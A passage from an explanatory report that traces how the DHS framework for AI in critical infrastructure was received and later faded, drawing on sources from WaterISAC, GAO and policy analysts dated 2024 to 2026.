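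The framework reached some of the operators it was for. On November 19, 2024, Zupan (2024), in *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI*, encouraged members of WaterISAC, the water sector's center for sharing security information, to review the framework if they were using or considering AI. This doesn't show that any utility changed how it bought or ran an AI system.

The sources consulted do not document any organization putting the framework into practice, or any revision or withdrawal by DHS. Digital Policy Alert's *DHS roles and responsibilities framework for Artificial Intelligence in critical infrastructure*, an entry in a technology policy database, lists the framework as "adopted", meaning only that DHS issued it, and shows no event after November 14, 2024.

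As a living document, the framework also needed people to revise it, but the board was gone by March 2025. DHS told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that it had also paused related work under Biden's 2024 memorandum on infrastructure security because of an executive order of March 21, 2025. GAO has recommended that DHS improve its guidance on assessing AI risks, and lists that recommendation as open.

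CISA, which had supplied the three risk categories, later lost influence over the subject. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November 2026 that the agency was missing from a new White House group on AI, and that experts expected the group to struggle with infrastructure operators as a result. A month later, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, wrote that "few guardrails have emerged" to ensure that people understand and manage AI's most acute risks, and that these guardrails are especially important for critical infrastructure. Their judgment suggests that the framework did not take hold as widely as Mayorkas hoped, though some operators may have followed it without announcing it.
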